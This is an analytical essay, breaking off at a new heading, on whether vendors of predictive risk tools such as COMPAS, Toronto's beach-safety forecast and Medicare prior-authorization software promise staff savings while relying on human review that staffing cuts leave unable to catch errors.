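# Predictive AI sold to cut staff, and the human review it depends on

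## The accusation against vendors, and the terms needed to judge it

Predictive AI is software that uses past data to estimate a person's future outcome or need, as a basis for a decision about that person. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Insurers use it to estimate how long a patient will need care, and courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Vendors often offer these tools as a way to save staff time, and the buyers (hospitals, insurers, courts, agencies) are often short of staff. When a tool errs, the vendor or buyer commonly replies that a person made the final decision. The strength of that reply depends on what the person had the time, information and authority to do.

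### Toronto's beaches, 2022

In one of the better-documented examples, Toronto's public health department began using a forecasting model from Cann Forecast, a Montreal startup, in June 2022 to decide each day whether two of the city's most polluted beaches, Sunnyside and Marie Curtis, were safe for swimming. The city had previously relied on laboratory counts of the bacterium E. coli, with a limit of 100 per 100 millilitres. Laboratory results take up to 24 hours, so each day's decision was based on the previous day's water. The model offered a same-day estimate from rainfall, wind direction, temperature, the cloudiness of the water and a few other readings. Swim Drink Fish, a water advocacy group, lists these inputs in its guide *Predictive Models 101*. Cann Forecast advertised its advisories as "90% accurate on average", according to The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence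 to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022).

At Sunnyside the water exceeded the limit on 50 days that summer. The forecast was right on 19 of them, and the beach stayed open on the other 31. By The Information's count, the old method would have left it open on 23 of those 50 days. The department confirmed the analysis. In mid-August it discovered that the Sunnyside forecasts had relied on faulty weather data, so some of the errors may have come from the data and not from the model.

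A department spokesperson told the outlet that staff had made every decision to post a beach as safe or unsafe, after reviewing the forecast for anomalies. The spokesperson did not respond when the outlet asked whether staff had ever overridden the model by deciding against its forecast. The city's own published data show that they had not, since the posted flags at both beaches never differed from the forecasts.

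Staff had grounds to disagree. The previous day's sample would have closed Sunnyside correctly on 27 unsafe days and the model did so on 19, so on at least eight days staff had a failed sample and still opened the beach. Policy probably explains this better than carelessness. The Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022) reported that the forecasts superseded the daily tests even when a test showed high counts, because the department reasoned that the water might have improved since the sample. A reviewer working under that rule has little to review. Isabel Fleisher of Swim Drink Fish said that the manager in charge acknowledged problems with the forecasts when she met him in mid-July, but the flags continued to follow the forecasts.

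The pilot ended with the season, and the city went back to laboratory tests in 2023. The City of Toronto's page on beach water gave summer 2025 as the target for an improved model, but Global News' *Heading to the beach this summer?* (2026) describes only E. coli testing at the ten supervised beaches. A similar kind of model is still in use elsewhere in Ontario, but there it supplements weekly laboratory monitoring. The local health unit vouches for the model's accuracy and extended it to another beach this June, according to Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *Predictive Modeling Program Expanded to Pelee Island's East Park Beach* (2026).

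### The accusation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, open *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* with the Toronto case. They accuse vendors of selling these tools on a promise of "full automation and elimination of jobs". When someone raises bias or a catastrophic failure, the vendors "retreat to the fine print", where they tell buyers not to use the tool on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan call the result over-automation, meaning that buyers use a tool for tasks beyond its capability because the vendor promised them automation.

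On the economic side of the argument, Narayanan told The Information that "human oversight would negate the cost savings" buyers were hoping for. Taken literally, this is too strong, because checking a case can take less time than deciding it from scratch, and a tool that handles the easy cases may free staff for the hard ones. But the savings come from cutting the same staff hours that review requires, so a buyer that has already taken most of the savings has to explain who will do the review.

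The accusation contains three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

- Vendors sell the tools as replacements for staff. Sales material and contracts can confirm or refute this.
- Vendors and buyers invoke human review after a failure. Their public statements show whether they do, and their earlier documents show whether they had told anyone beforehand.
- The review cannot do the work they ask of it. Here the evidence has to come from the time staff have per case, from records of overrides, and from experiments in which people face a model's mistakes.

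The Toronto case supports the claims about the defence and the quality of review, but barely supports the one about jobs. The city paid CA$30,000 to get results faster and kept taking daily samples, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it meant to cut staff. The vendor, Cann Forecast, did not cite any fine print. It declined to comment and referred questions to the department, so the defence came from the city.

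Kapoor and Narayanan's other examples are just as mixed. Epic, whose sepsis model went into hundreds of US hospitals, is clearly a vendor, while the Allegheny child-welfare tool serves a county government. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a system to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations, and Kapoor and Narayanan write that no human was in the loop to override the system. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) instead reports that a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why its score was high. If so, human review was present but useless. Cases in which a public agency over-automates on its own initiative are evidence about how well review works, but not about what vendors promise.

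### Predictions, scores and errors

The word "AI" covers both chatbots and the software that banks use to evaluate loan applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Snake Oil* that the two have little in common. Chatbots are generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The loan software is predictive AI, which produces an estimate about a person, usually a number. Rapid progress in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that anyone can predict whether a person will be rearrested.

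Predictive AI also differs from software that applies a written rule. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a college that wants to automate admissions. The college could admit everyone with a test score above a set mark and at least one extracurricular activity, which is a policy that people wrote and can debate. It could instead train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, which would automate their judgement along with their prejudices. Or it could train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the best predictions. In that case no person writes the admission rule, and the model derives it from whatever best predicts grades in the data. The paper calls only this last design predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and the prediction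 drives a decision about that individual. "Predictive AI" is a slightly wider term, because it also includes simple point scores that involve no machine learning. Toronto's beach model falls outside both terms, because its forecasts were not about individuals.

Most of these tools produce a risk score, a number or class for how likely the outcome is. The vendor or the buyer sets a threshold, and a score above it raises an alert or puts the person in a higher risk class. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop a condition, and that a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of them correctly. The tool has raised 70 false alarms (false positives) and missed 20 patients (false negatives). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that prove correct, is 30%. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patients it classed correctly, is 91%, but a tool that never raised an alert would reach 95%. An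 advertised accuracy of 90% is of little use to a buyer who does not also know how common the event is and how many cases the tool misses.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the same tool now flags 200 patients and catches 40 of the 50, misses fall from 20 to 10, but false alarms rise to 160 and staff have twice as many alerts to check. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm and on how many alerts the staff can handle, so it is partly a staffing decision, even if a software engineer makes it.

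Human review means a person examines the model's output and has the power to change the decision. It can come before the decision takes effect, as in Toronto, where staff looked at the forecast before they posted the flag. It can also come afterwards, through an appeal or an audit, when the person affected may already have lost a benefit or spent weeks in jail. The errors reviewers can find also depend on which cases they see. Staff who check only the 100 flagged patients can find the false alarms, but not the 20 patients the model missed, who are among the other 900.

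Official terms often blur these distinctions. Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) defines semi-automated decision-making as a system in which a human is involved in the process, which covers both reviewers who examine the case carefully and those who only sign off. Rubber-stamping means signing off without examining the case. A low override rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping on its own, because a reviewer of a near-perfect model would also seldom object. Toronto's override rate of zero points to rubber-stamping only because the number of errors is also known.

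One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Shea Brown, who heads the consulting firm Babl AI, told The Information that public agencies rely on such tools because of this bias, and that people defer partly to shift responsibility onto the program. In Toronto, though, the department's rule about superseding the tests would have produced the same flags even without automation bias.

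### How far the accusation generalises

Kapoor and Narayanan call failures like Toronto's "the default state of affairs" for risk prediction tools. Their main support for this broad claim is *Against Predictive Optimization*, which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas. The four reviewed 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests, and found 47 applications that fitted their definition. They chose eight of these for close study because the decisions were serious and the tools were widespread. The eight cover pretrial release (COMPAS), child maltreatment, hiring, school dropout, lending, suicide risk, medical need and life insurance.

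They raise seven objections to each tool. A correct prediction can still lead to a poor decision: a student likely to drop out because they are moving to another city will gain little from a programme to keep students enrolled. Models often predict a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of crime. A model that fits the population it was built on may fit another badly. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Error rates differ between demographic groups, and no technical adjustment fully removes the differences. People change their behaviour to suit the score. People harmed by a decision need a way to contest it, which the tools rarely provide.

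Wang and colleagues found that developers commonly claimed their products were accurate, fair, and able to save human decision-makers time. Their project website quotes two of the efficiency claims. The lending company Upstart states that it fully automates over 75% of its loan decisions, and Velogica, a life-insurance tool, is claimed to need human underwriting on less than 5% of applications. But an organisation that lets people contest its decisions must explain each decision, show people the data it holds about them, and pay someone to review appeals and correct errors. That work uses up the staff time that the tool was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues thought that none of the eight applications offered satisfactory contestability, and they suggest that the cost may be the reason. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor write more bluntly that efficiency "is exactly what results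 in a lack of accountability".

This argument is based on how the tools work; nobody in the study counted hours or costs before and after a purchase. More than half of the 56 pairings of tool and objection in the 2023 draft rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica. The authors plausibly attribute this largely to developers' secrecy and a shortage of research, but whether those objections apply remains an open question. In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, their own account of the paper, Kapoor and Narayanan also overstate slightly when they write that companies claim to eliminate human discretion entirely. Upstart's figure leaves up to a quarter of loan decisions with some human involvement. The draft called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published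 in 2024 drops that phrase but keeps the demand that developers carry the burden of proof.

The paper also concedes that a score may go to a person who weighs it with other factors, and that its analysis applies less strongly the further a system departs from the paper's definition. So the defence that a human decides is relevant, if it is true.

### The comparison with unaided judgement

Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor measure the tools against perfection. Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that they should be compared with what institutions do now, which he thinks is usually worse. Interviewers react to clothes and nerves, and decision-makers get tired. Bias in software is also easier to find and repair. Researchers showed that a US healthcare algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a proxy for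 need, and they could remove most of the bias by reformulating it. Inzlicht doubts that anyone could do the same with human decision-makers. Wang and colleagues grant much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, but add that simple formulas a clerk can work out by hand are often as accurate as machine learning.

The case for statistical rules over expert judgement goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) sets out the mathematics behind it. Among people whose recorded data *x* are identical, let *q*ₓ be the share who go on to have the outcome. To get the most predictions right on average, the best policy is to predict "yes" for everyone in the group if *q*ₓ is above one half and "no" for everyone if it is below. With ten such people and *q*ₓ = 0.3, "no" for all ten gives seven correct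 answers. A reviewer who sees only the same data and picks three of the ten for a "yes" will get 5.8 right on average. The reviewer can beat the rule only by knowing something that is not in *x*. The rule therefore wins largely because the comparison counts averages over many people and allows only machine-readable data.

Human performance is hard to measure when comparing people with algorithms. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) cites research suggesting that replacing bail judges with an algorithm would bring large gains, but cautions against drawing that conclusion from such results. Decisions reflect incentives as well as information, and estimates of a decision-maker's error rates are imprecise when the number of cases is small.

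Inzlicht's standard is still fair, and he accepts that buyers must test whether a tool improves on current practice. Toronto's tool did not, catching 19 unsafe days at Sunnyside when the laboratory caught 27. But the standard is hard to reconcile with the defence that a person had the last word. If a tool judges better than the staff, their overrides will on average make its decisions worse, unless they have information the model lacks. A vendor who advertises superior accuracy and then cites the reviewer's final say after a failure should be able to name that information. In Toronto it was the previous day's sample, which the department had told its staff to set aside.

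## What vendors promise buyers and what their manuals and contracts say

A vendor can promise a buyer that a tool will let fewer staff handle the same caseload, reduce the time each case takes, or make decisions more accurate or consistent. If cases take less time, the buyer can use the time saved to review cases more closely, take on more cases or cut posts. Making better decisions may take more staff time. In *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, Kapoor and Narayanan accuse vendors of promising to eliminate jobs, so a brochure that promises only speed or accuracy is not enough to support that accusation.

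The best-documented product is COMPAS, which Northpointe first developed in 1998 for prisons, jails, probation and parole. Staff enter a person's criminal record and questionnaire answers, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) contains the company's answers to agencies considering buying it, and its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) is the manual for agency staff. *Northpointe Suite* (2017) is a sales brochure from equivant, the company selling COMPAS by then.

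In healthcare, the most recent claims come from companies that handle prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before a treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose six of them for a pilot called WISeR, due to start in six states in January 2026. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* profiles all six, and Pennic (2025), in *AI Prior Authorization*, describes Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma. Both are trade-press articles that relay company statements, so they show how the companies advertise but not what their contracts contain. There is even less evidence of what Epic promised buyers of its sepsis model, because Kapoor and Narayanan quote the company's 2021 defence but no sales statement.

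| Product and date | Claim to buyers | Kind of promise | Statement on human review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2012 | 10 minutes to an hour per assessment; "efficient and effective time management" | Faster work, better decisions | A professional makes the final decision; expected override rate of 8% to 15% | Northpointe; *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* |
| Northpointe Suite (includes COMPAS), 2017 | "Automated decision support" that improves accuracy | Better decisions | Practitioners make the decisions; nothing on overrides | equivant |
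| Epic sepsis model, 2021 | None quoted | Unknown | Hospital workflows around the tools "give the tools purpose" | *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* |
| Cohere Unify, late 2025 | Automates up to 90% of requests | Faster work, with far fewer cases for staff | None quoted from Cohere; CMS requires vendors to have clinicians who validate decisions | TechTarget |
| Genzeon HIP One, late 2025 | "Hyperautomation" of complex processes from end to end | Faster work, with fewer manual steps | People check accuracy and prevent inappropriate denials | TechTarget |
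| Humata, late 2025 | Aims for 90% "touchless" requests; answers in days, not weeks | Faster work, with far fewer cases for staff | The software can only approve; a clinician reviews the rest | TechTarget; Pennic |

None of these statements promises fewer staff outright. The prior authorization companies come close, and COMPAS's vendor does not.

### COMPAS and the expected override

Northpointe sold COMPAS partly as a way to save time. It writes in the guide that brevity and efficiency are critical in "overloaded and crowded criminal justice systems", and that it designed COMPAS with them in mind. It told buyers that an agency could save time by running two short risk scales on everyone and keeping the full assessment for people who scored high. It also said that offenders could fill in part of the questionnaire themselves, and that links to other databases would spare staff from typing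 the same data twice. An agency could use any of these savings to cut posts, but Northpointe did not suggest it. It had little reason to, because it charged an annual licence fee per user, and a probation office with fewer officers would have bought fewer licences.

Northpointe openly told buyers who asked about discretion that the criminal justice professional makes the final decision on a person's risk level and that the statistics remain "in a decision support capacity". It also told them to expect staff to override 8% to 15% of scores, and the figure in the guide is about 10%. Northpointe put all this in writing four years before the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS's errors, so it did not add the human decision-maker in response to that report.

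Northpointe cites no study for its 10% override figure, so its origin is unclear. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), quotes a state corrections manual that repeats the figure almost word for word. The figure is a useful yardstick, because an office where staff override 1% of scores is not using the tool as its vendor expected. But it cannot show whether staff change the right scores. Northpointe reports an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 for its general recidivism scale in a sample of 2,328 people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, and a coin toss would give 0.5. COMPAS therefore puts roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, so staff have many errors to look for.

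Some of Northpointe's advice on overrides seems to conflict with its own research. Northpointe explains in the guide that the violence scale ignores the current offence because a violent current offence did not predict later violence in general. But it also says that the type of current crime might justify an override on grounds of policy and professional experience. If the research is right, an officer who raises a person's risk level for that reason makes the prediction less accurate. The officer may be following a sensible policy, such as closer supervision for violent offenders, but is not correcting an error in the model.

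Northpointe also wants staff to look closely at scores that seem to contradict a person's record. Its example is a 51-year-old man who scores 10 out of 10 for history of violence but only 3 for predicted risk of violence. The prediction is low mostly because he is older and was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his predicted risk would be 8. Northpointe explains why the research supports the 3, but still recommends that staff consider an override in such cases.

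Other instructions give the reviewer specific information to act on. Northpointe recommends separate tools for sexual and domestic assault, where details of the offence do help to predict reoffending. It warns buyers that a high score can be misleading when an older person's previous arrest was many years ago. The software also flags the 5% to 10% of people whose answers look evasive or inconsistent, so that staff can interview them again. An officer with time to follow up on these points could well do better than the score alone.

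### Prior authorization

TechTarget reports that Cohere handles over 12 million prior authorization requests a year and claims to automate up to 90%. If it reached 90% on all of them, people would review about 1.2 million. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, aims to automate the whole process with AI agents, including drafting appeals. None of the companies mentions jobs, but a buyer whose staff used to read every request can infer that automating 90% of them would reduce the number of staff it needs.

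Humata's design avoids the contradiction that Kapoor and Narayanan criticize. As Pennic describes it, the software compares a patient's documents with Medicare's criteria and either approves the request or passes it to a clinician, but cannot refuse it. The company can therefore keep its promises of both automation and human review, because the software handles the easy approvals and clinicians handle everything else. A wrong automatic approval wastes Medicare's money and may expose a patient to a useless procedure, but it does not deprive anyone of care they need. The pilot also covers only 17 items and services with a history of fraud, waste or potential harm, including knee arthroscopy, which does little for people over 65.

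The payment terms are more worrying. CMS pays the companies according to how much they save Medicare, with adjustments for measures such as the experience of doctors and hospitals. Because approvals save nothing, the savings have to come from requests that a clinician turns down or a doctor never submits. The reviewer who is supposed to protect the patient therefore works for a company that earns more when the reviewer refuses a request. Critics of the pilot expected it to limit access to care, and some lawmakers tried to cancel it before it began.

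Reviewers may also depend on the software for the information they see. Genzeon's system summarises the clinical record, compares it with guidelines and sorts cases by complexity before a person takes over. If the summary leaves out a relevant note, the reviewer will find it only by reading the original record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

These products are borderline predictive AI, since matching documents with written criteria is closer to applying a rule than to forecasting an outcome. The boldest claims in the table therefore come from software that does little predicting. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case against risk prediction tools in particular, but only partly, because the lender Upstart and the life-insurance tool Velogica do predict, and their automation rates are part of their appeal.

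Buyers can also want a tool for reasons unrelated to staff. Wang and colleagues point out that a prediction seems to rest on objective patterns, while a rule that officials wrote looks like an opinion that others can dispute. An agency under political pressure may therefore buy a tool even if it saves no time.

### How responsibility passes to the user

When a score contributes to a bad decision, the vendor's manuals and contracts usually make the buyer or the individual user responsible. The case of Eric Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, shows most of the steps by which this happens.

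**Intended use.** A statement of intended use protects whoever issues it, because any other use becomes the user's responsibility. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also warned that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in deciding the sentence. The judge also cited them, along with the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. The corrections department had issued the warning, and the judge had to defend his use of the scores.

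Northpointe leaves the final decision to the professional, and the court made a similar principle binding on judges. They may consider a COMPAS score, but it must not be the determinative factor, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the court upheld the sentence. Judges can nearly always meet this requirement, because every defendant has an offence and most have a record. COMPAS risk scores are themselves based largely on criminal history, so a judge who relied on the score can cite the record behind it as an independent reason.

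The buyer also has to check whether the tool works on its own population. Northpointe called a local validation study prudent "in case of any court challenges" and offered to do one. In the same answer, it said its many local studies had found no statistically significant departure from the national norms, which a buyer could easily take as a reason to skip the study. Wisconsin chose Northpointe's COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and had not completed a validation study when the court ruled four years later.

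Buyers also make some of the technical choices, so the vendor can fairly say that they helped produce the result. A COMPAS score is a rank within a comparison group, so a 4 means that about 60% of the group looks riskier and 30% less risky. The agency picks that group from eight options, divided by sex and by setting, such as prison or probation. It can also move the threshold for "high risk". Northpointe's default for violence is 8, which puts the top 30% of the comparison group in the high class. A cautious rural county might choose 7, which raises the share to 40%, and a big city might choose 9, which lowers it to 20%.

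**Limits on liability.** The contract also limits what the vendor has to pay. The public clauses quoted here are general software terms that do not mention predictions, but they show the form such limits take. Under a contract in the public records of South Bend, Indiana, the software company JusticeTrax accepts no liability for lost savings, indirect damages or "any claim by any other party", and its total liability "shall not exceed the license fees paid hereunder". If a Tyler Technologies program has a defect under warranty, the buyer's only remedy is for the company to correct it with a technique chosen "in its sole discretion" and, if that fails, to refund the unused part of the licence fee. Tyler is not responsible for defects that the buyer did not report, or for those in a program that the buyer has "modified, misused, or damaged".

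Suppose a county buys a risk score on such terms for $50,000, and a programming error keeps 100 people in jail for an extra week. If they sue the county, it cannot pass their claims on to the vendor, because the terms exclude claims by other parties. It can recover at most $50,000 for its other losses, and under terms like Tyler's, only if it noticed the error and reported it.

A wrong prediction might not count as a defect, because a tool that estimates probabilities will sometimes give a 9 to someone who never offends again, even when it works as designed. Northpointe told buyers that statistical procedures "cannot claim to be without error". That is true, and it also makes it very hard to show that any particular error was the vendor's fault.

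Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis received his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, such as 12 previous arrests. He could dispute the arrest count, but he could not find out how much it had added to his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found this sufficient because he and the judge had the same document and he could argue that the scores were wrong.

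Secrecy is a problem for the reviewer as much as for the defendant. A judge who sees a high score and a long record cannot tell how heavily the score already counts that record. If the judge then adds weight for the record, the same arrests count twice. Even the lawyers in the appeal disagreed about what the software did. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state argued that it only compared men with other men. Northpointe lists separate male and female comparison groups, which fits the state's account but does not rule out Loomis's.

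The court required written warnings to accompany every COMPAS score at sentencing. The warnings state that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies raised questions about bias against minorities, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that its makers had not developed it for sentencing. The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much to rely on a score. They seem unlikely to, because a judge who reads them still cannot tell whether an 8 should be a 7 or a 4.

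Even when the formula is secret, though, anyone with the scores and the later arrest records can test whether a tool predicts well on average. New York did so in 2012 and found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. California's prison system commissioned two studies. The first, in 2007, could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals, and the second, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Secrecy does prevent a reviewer from checking why one person scored high, and reviewers have to decide one person's case at a time. In fairness to Northpointe, it asked to file a brief in the Wisconsin case, but the state's Supreme Court refused, over one justice's objection.

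### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident with an automated system tends to fall on a human operator who had limited control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, with its usual protections switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.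 At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and crew responses, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. CNN left this to the second half of its story. Elish contrasts these reports with 1986 press coverage of an earlier Airbus model, in which an expert promised that the computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". US regulations made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight, and an autopilot meets its certification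 standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed.

Risk scores come with similar paperwork. A manual that leaves the final decision to a professional serves the same purpose as the rule about the pilot in command, and the reminder that all predictions are probabilistic serves the same purpose as the certificate. The COMPAS guide also requires officers to record a reason when they override a score, so that supervisors can monitor overrides, but not when they agree with it. This is good record-keeping, but it puts a little pressure on officers to agree, because an override leaves them more open to blame, especially if the person whose risk level they lowered goes on to commit a violent crime.

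The comparison does not fit every reviewer. Loomis's judge was free to ignore the score and had far more control than the pilots did. It fits Toronto's beach staff better, because their department had told them that the forecast superseded the laboratory test. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the manufacturer. By the time the story broke, investigators had spent months tracing the causes to the software. A risk score's errors also tend to emerge slowly, through statistics, which may direct attention to the vendor. When someone an official released commits a single crime, people are much more likely to blame the official.

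### The vendors' case

Vendors can reply that it is honest to sell these tools as decision support. A vendor that tells buyers beforehand to expect disagreement in one case out of ten has not claimed that the tool can work alone. MHS, which publishes a competing assessment called the LS/CMI, also discusses overrides openly in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*. A score too weak to settle a case may still be worth having, and the alternative is often worse than critics admit. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that the choice of treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice.

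They can also point out that local staff have information that the model lacks. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of information. An officer who learns that an arrest record belongs to someone else should override the score. But Northpointe also lists demeanour, eye contact and body language among the things COMPAS cannot detect, and those are much like the clothes and nerves that Inzlicht thinks mislead interviewers. A reviewer who overrides a score because of such impressions may be adding the errors that the buyer hoped to remove.

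The strongest reply is that vendors cannot control misuse. A vendor cannot stop a prosecutor from citing a score in court for a purpose that the sentencing report rules out. The buyer selects the comparison group, sets the threshold, trains the staff and makes the decision, so there is a case for making the buyer carry most of the liability. Giving vendors unlimited liability for every decision that involves a score would also raise prices or drive smaller vendors out of the market.

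This defence is weaker when the vendor welcomes the use in question. After the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* carried the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The text beneath it quotes the court's condition that judges use the tool properly and observe its limitations, but the headline promotes a use that the court said COMPAS was not developed for.

If a tool's usefulness depends on the workflows around it, as Epic's reply to its critics suggests, hospital staff must spend time on those workflows, and the vendor should state how much when it sells the tool. In its answers to buyers, Northpointe says how long an assessment takes to administer, how long training lasts and how often staff are likely to disagree with a score, but it also leaves out how much time an officer needs to decide whether to disagree.

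## How much review a staffing cut leaves

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and its staff spend 30 minutes on each. That takes 50,000 hours, the work of about 28 full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year. If the agency then buys a tool that recommends a decision in every case and cuts staff hours by 80%, the remaining 10,000 hours allow 6 minutes per case, or the old 30 minutes for one case in five.

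Six minutes may be enough to notice that a record belongs to someone else, but not to phone an employer or read a long medical file. Half an hour might be enough for those checks, but if every review took that long, four people in five would get no review.

### When a review pays for itself

The labour the agency saves in a year, before it pays the licence fee, is

*N* · *w* · (*t* − *r* · *t*ᵣ)

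where *N* is the number of cases, *w* the cost of an hour of staff time, *t* the hours a full decision used to take, *r* the share of cases that staff still review, and *t*ᵣ the hours each review takes. The expected harm from errors that nobody catches is

*N* · *e* · (1 − *r* · *c*) · *L*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the chance that a review catches an error if there is one, and *L* the average loss from an uncaught error, whoever bears it.

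Reviewing one more case costs *w* · *t*ᵣ in staff time. It prevents a loss of *L* only if the case contains an error and the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability *e* · *c*. So a review is worth its cost when *e* · *c* · *L* is greater than *w* · *t*ᵣ. This condition doesn't depend on the number of cases or on how long staff used to spend on a decision.

Suppose an hour of staff time costs $40, the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and each uncaught error costs someone $2,000. Suppose too that a 30-minute review catches 80% of errors and a 6-minute review catches 20%. For each case, the longer review costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $80. The shorter one costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of $20. The shorter review prevents more loss per dollar, but the extra 24 minutes are still worth paying for because they cost $16 and prevent another $60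 of expected loss.

| Review | Staff hours | Labour saved, less licence fee | Uncaught errors | Harm | Saving minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1.8m | 5,000 | $10.0m | −$8.2m |
| 6 minutes for every case | 10,000 | $1.4m | 4,000 | $8.0m | −$6.6m |
| 30 minutes for a random fifth | 10,000 | $1.4m | 4,200 | $8.4m | −$7.0m |
| 30 minutes for the fifth most likely to be wrong | 10,000 | $1.4m | 2,600 | $5.2m | −$3.8m |
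| 30 minutes for every case | 50,000 | −$0.2m | 1,000 | $2.0m | −$2.2m |

The fourth row assumes that the agency can pick out a fifth of cases containing 60% of the errors. This is the best case for cutting staff, since staff catch three times as many errors in the same 10,000 hours as they would by choosing cases at random. But the agency has to find those cases, and the model won't flag a case as doubtful if it gives a wrong prediction with high confidence.

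Staff also made mistakes before the agency bought the tool. If they decided 2% of cases wrongly, the old process did $4m of harm a year. At that error rate, the tool would be worth buying if the agency kept all its staff to review the output, but not if it cut them and gave each case six minutes of review. The tool with six-minute reviews would be better than the old process only if staff had been wrong in more than 3.3% of cases.

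The formulas leave out the cost of handling appeals and the harm done when reviewers overturn correct decisions. They also leave out the time spent on false alarms, a particular problem in hospitals.

### Who bears the loss

A buyer deciding how much review to fund has a financial reason to count only the share *b* of *L* that it will have to pay. Review then saves the buyer money only when *e* · *c* · *b* · *L* is greater than *w* · *t*ᵣ. The 30-minute review above saves the buyer money only if *b* is more than 25%.

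It will often be much lower. A patient who goes without care or a defendant who spends a month in jail costs the buyer little or nothing unless that person objects and wins. Suppose 5% of the people harmed object, win and recover exactly what they lost. Each review then saves the buyer an expected $4 and costs it $20, so a buyer looking only at its own budget will drop review, even though each dollar spent on it would prevent four dollars of harm.

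Appeals, penalties and lawsuits can change that result. If a quarter of the people harmed won full compensation, the buyer would break even on review. If only 5% won, the buyer would break even if it had to pay each of them five times their loss. A class action can also raise *b* by compensating people who never appealed. Timing also matters, because a manager who cuts review this year may have left by the time a court orders the agency to pay.

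Some errors make money for the buyer, which makes *b* negative. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment keeps what the treatment would have cost, and Medicare pays the companies in its WISeR pilot according to what they save. Such a buyer would lose money by correcting errors even if review were free. This incentive puts pressure on review, but it doesn't determine how every buyer will behave, because officials and doctors also have professional duties and few of them want to punish or neglect people by mistake.

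### Michigan's fraud software

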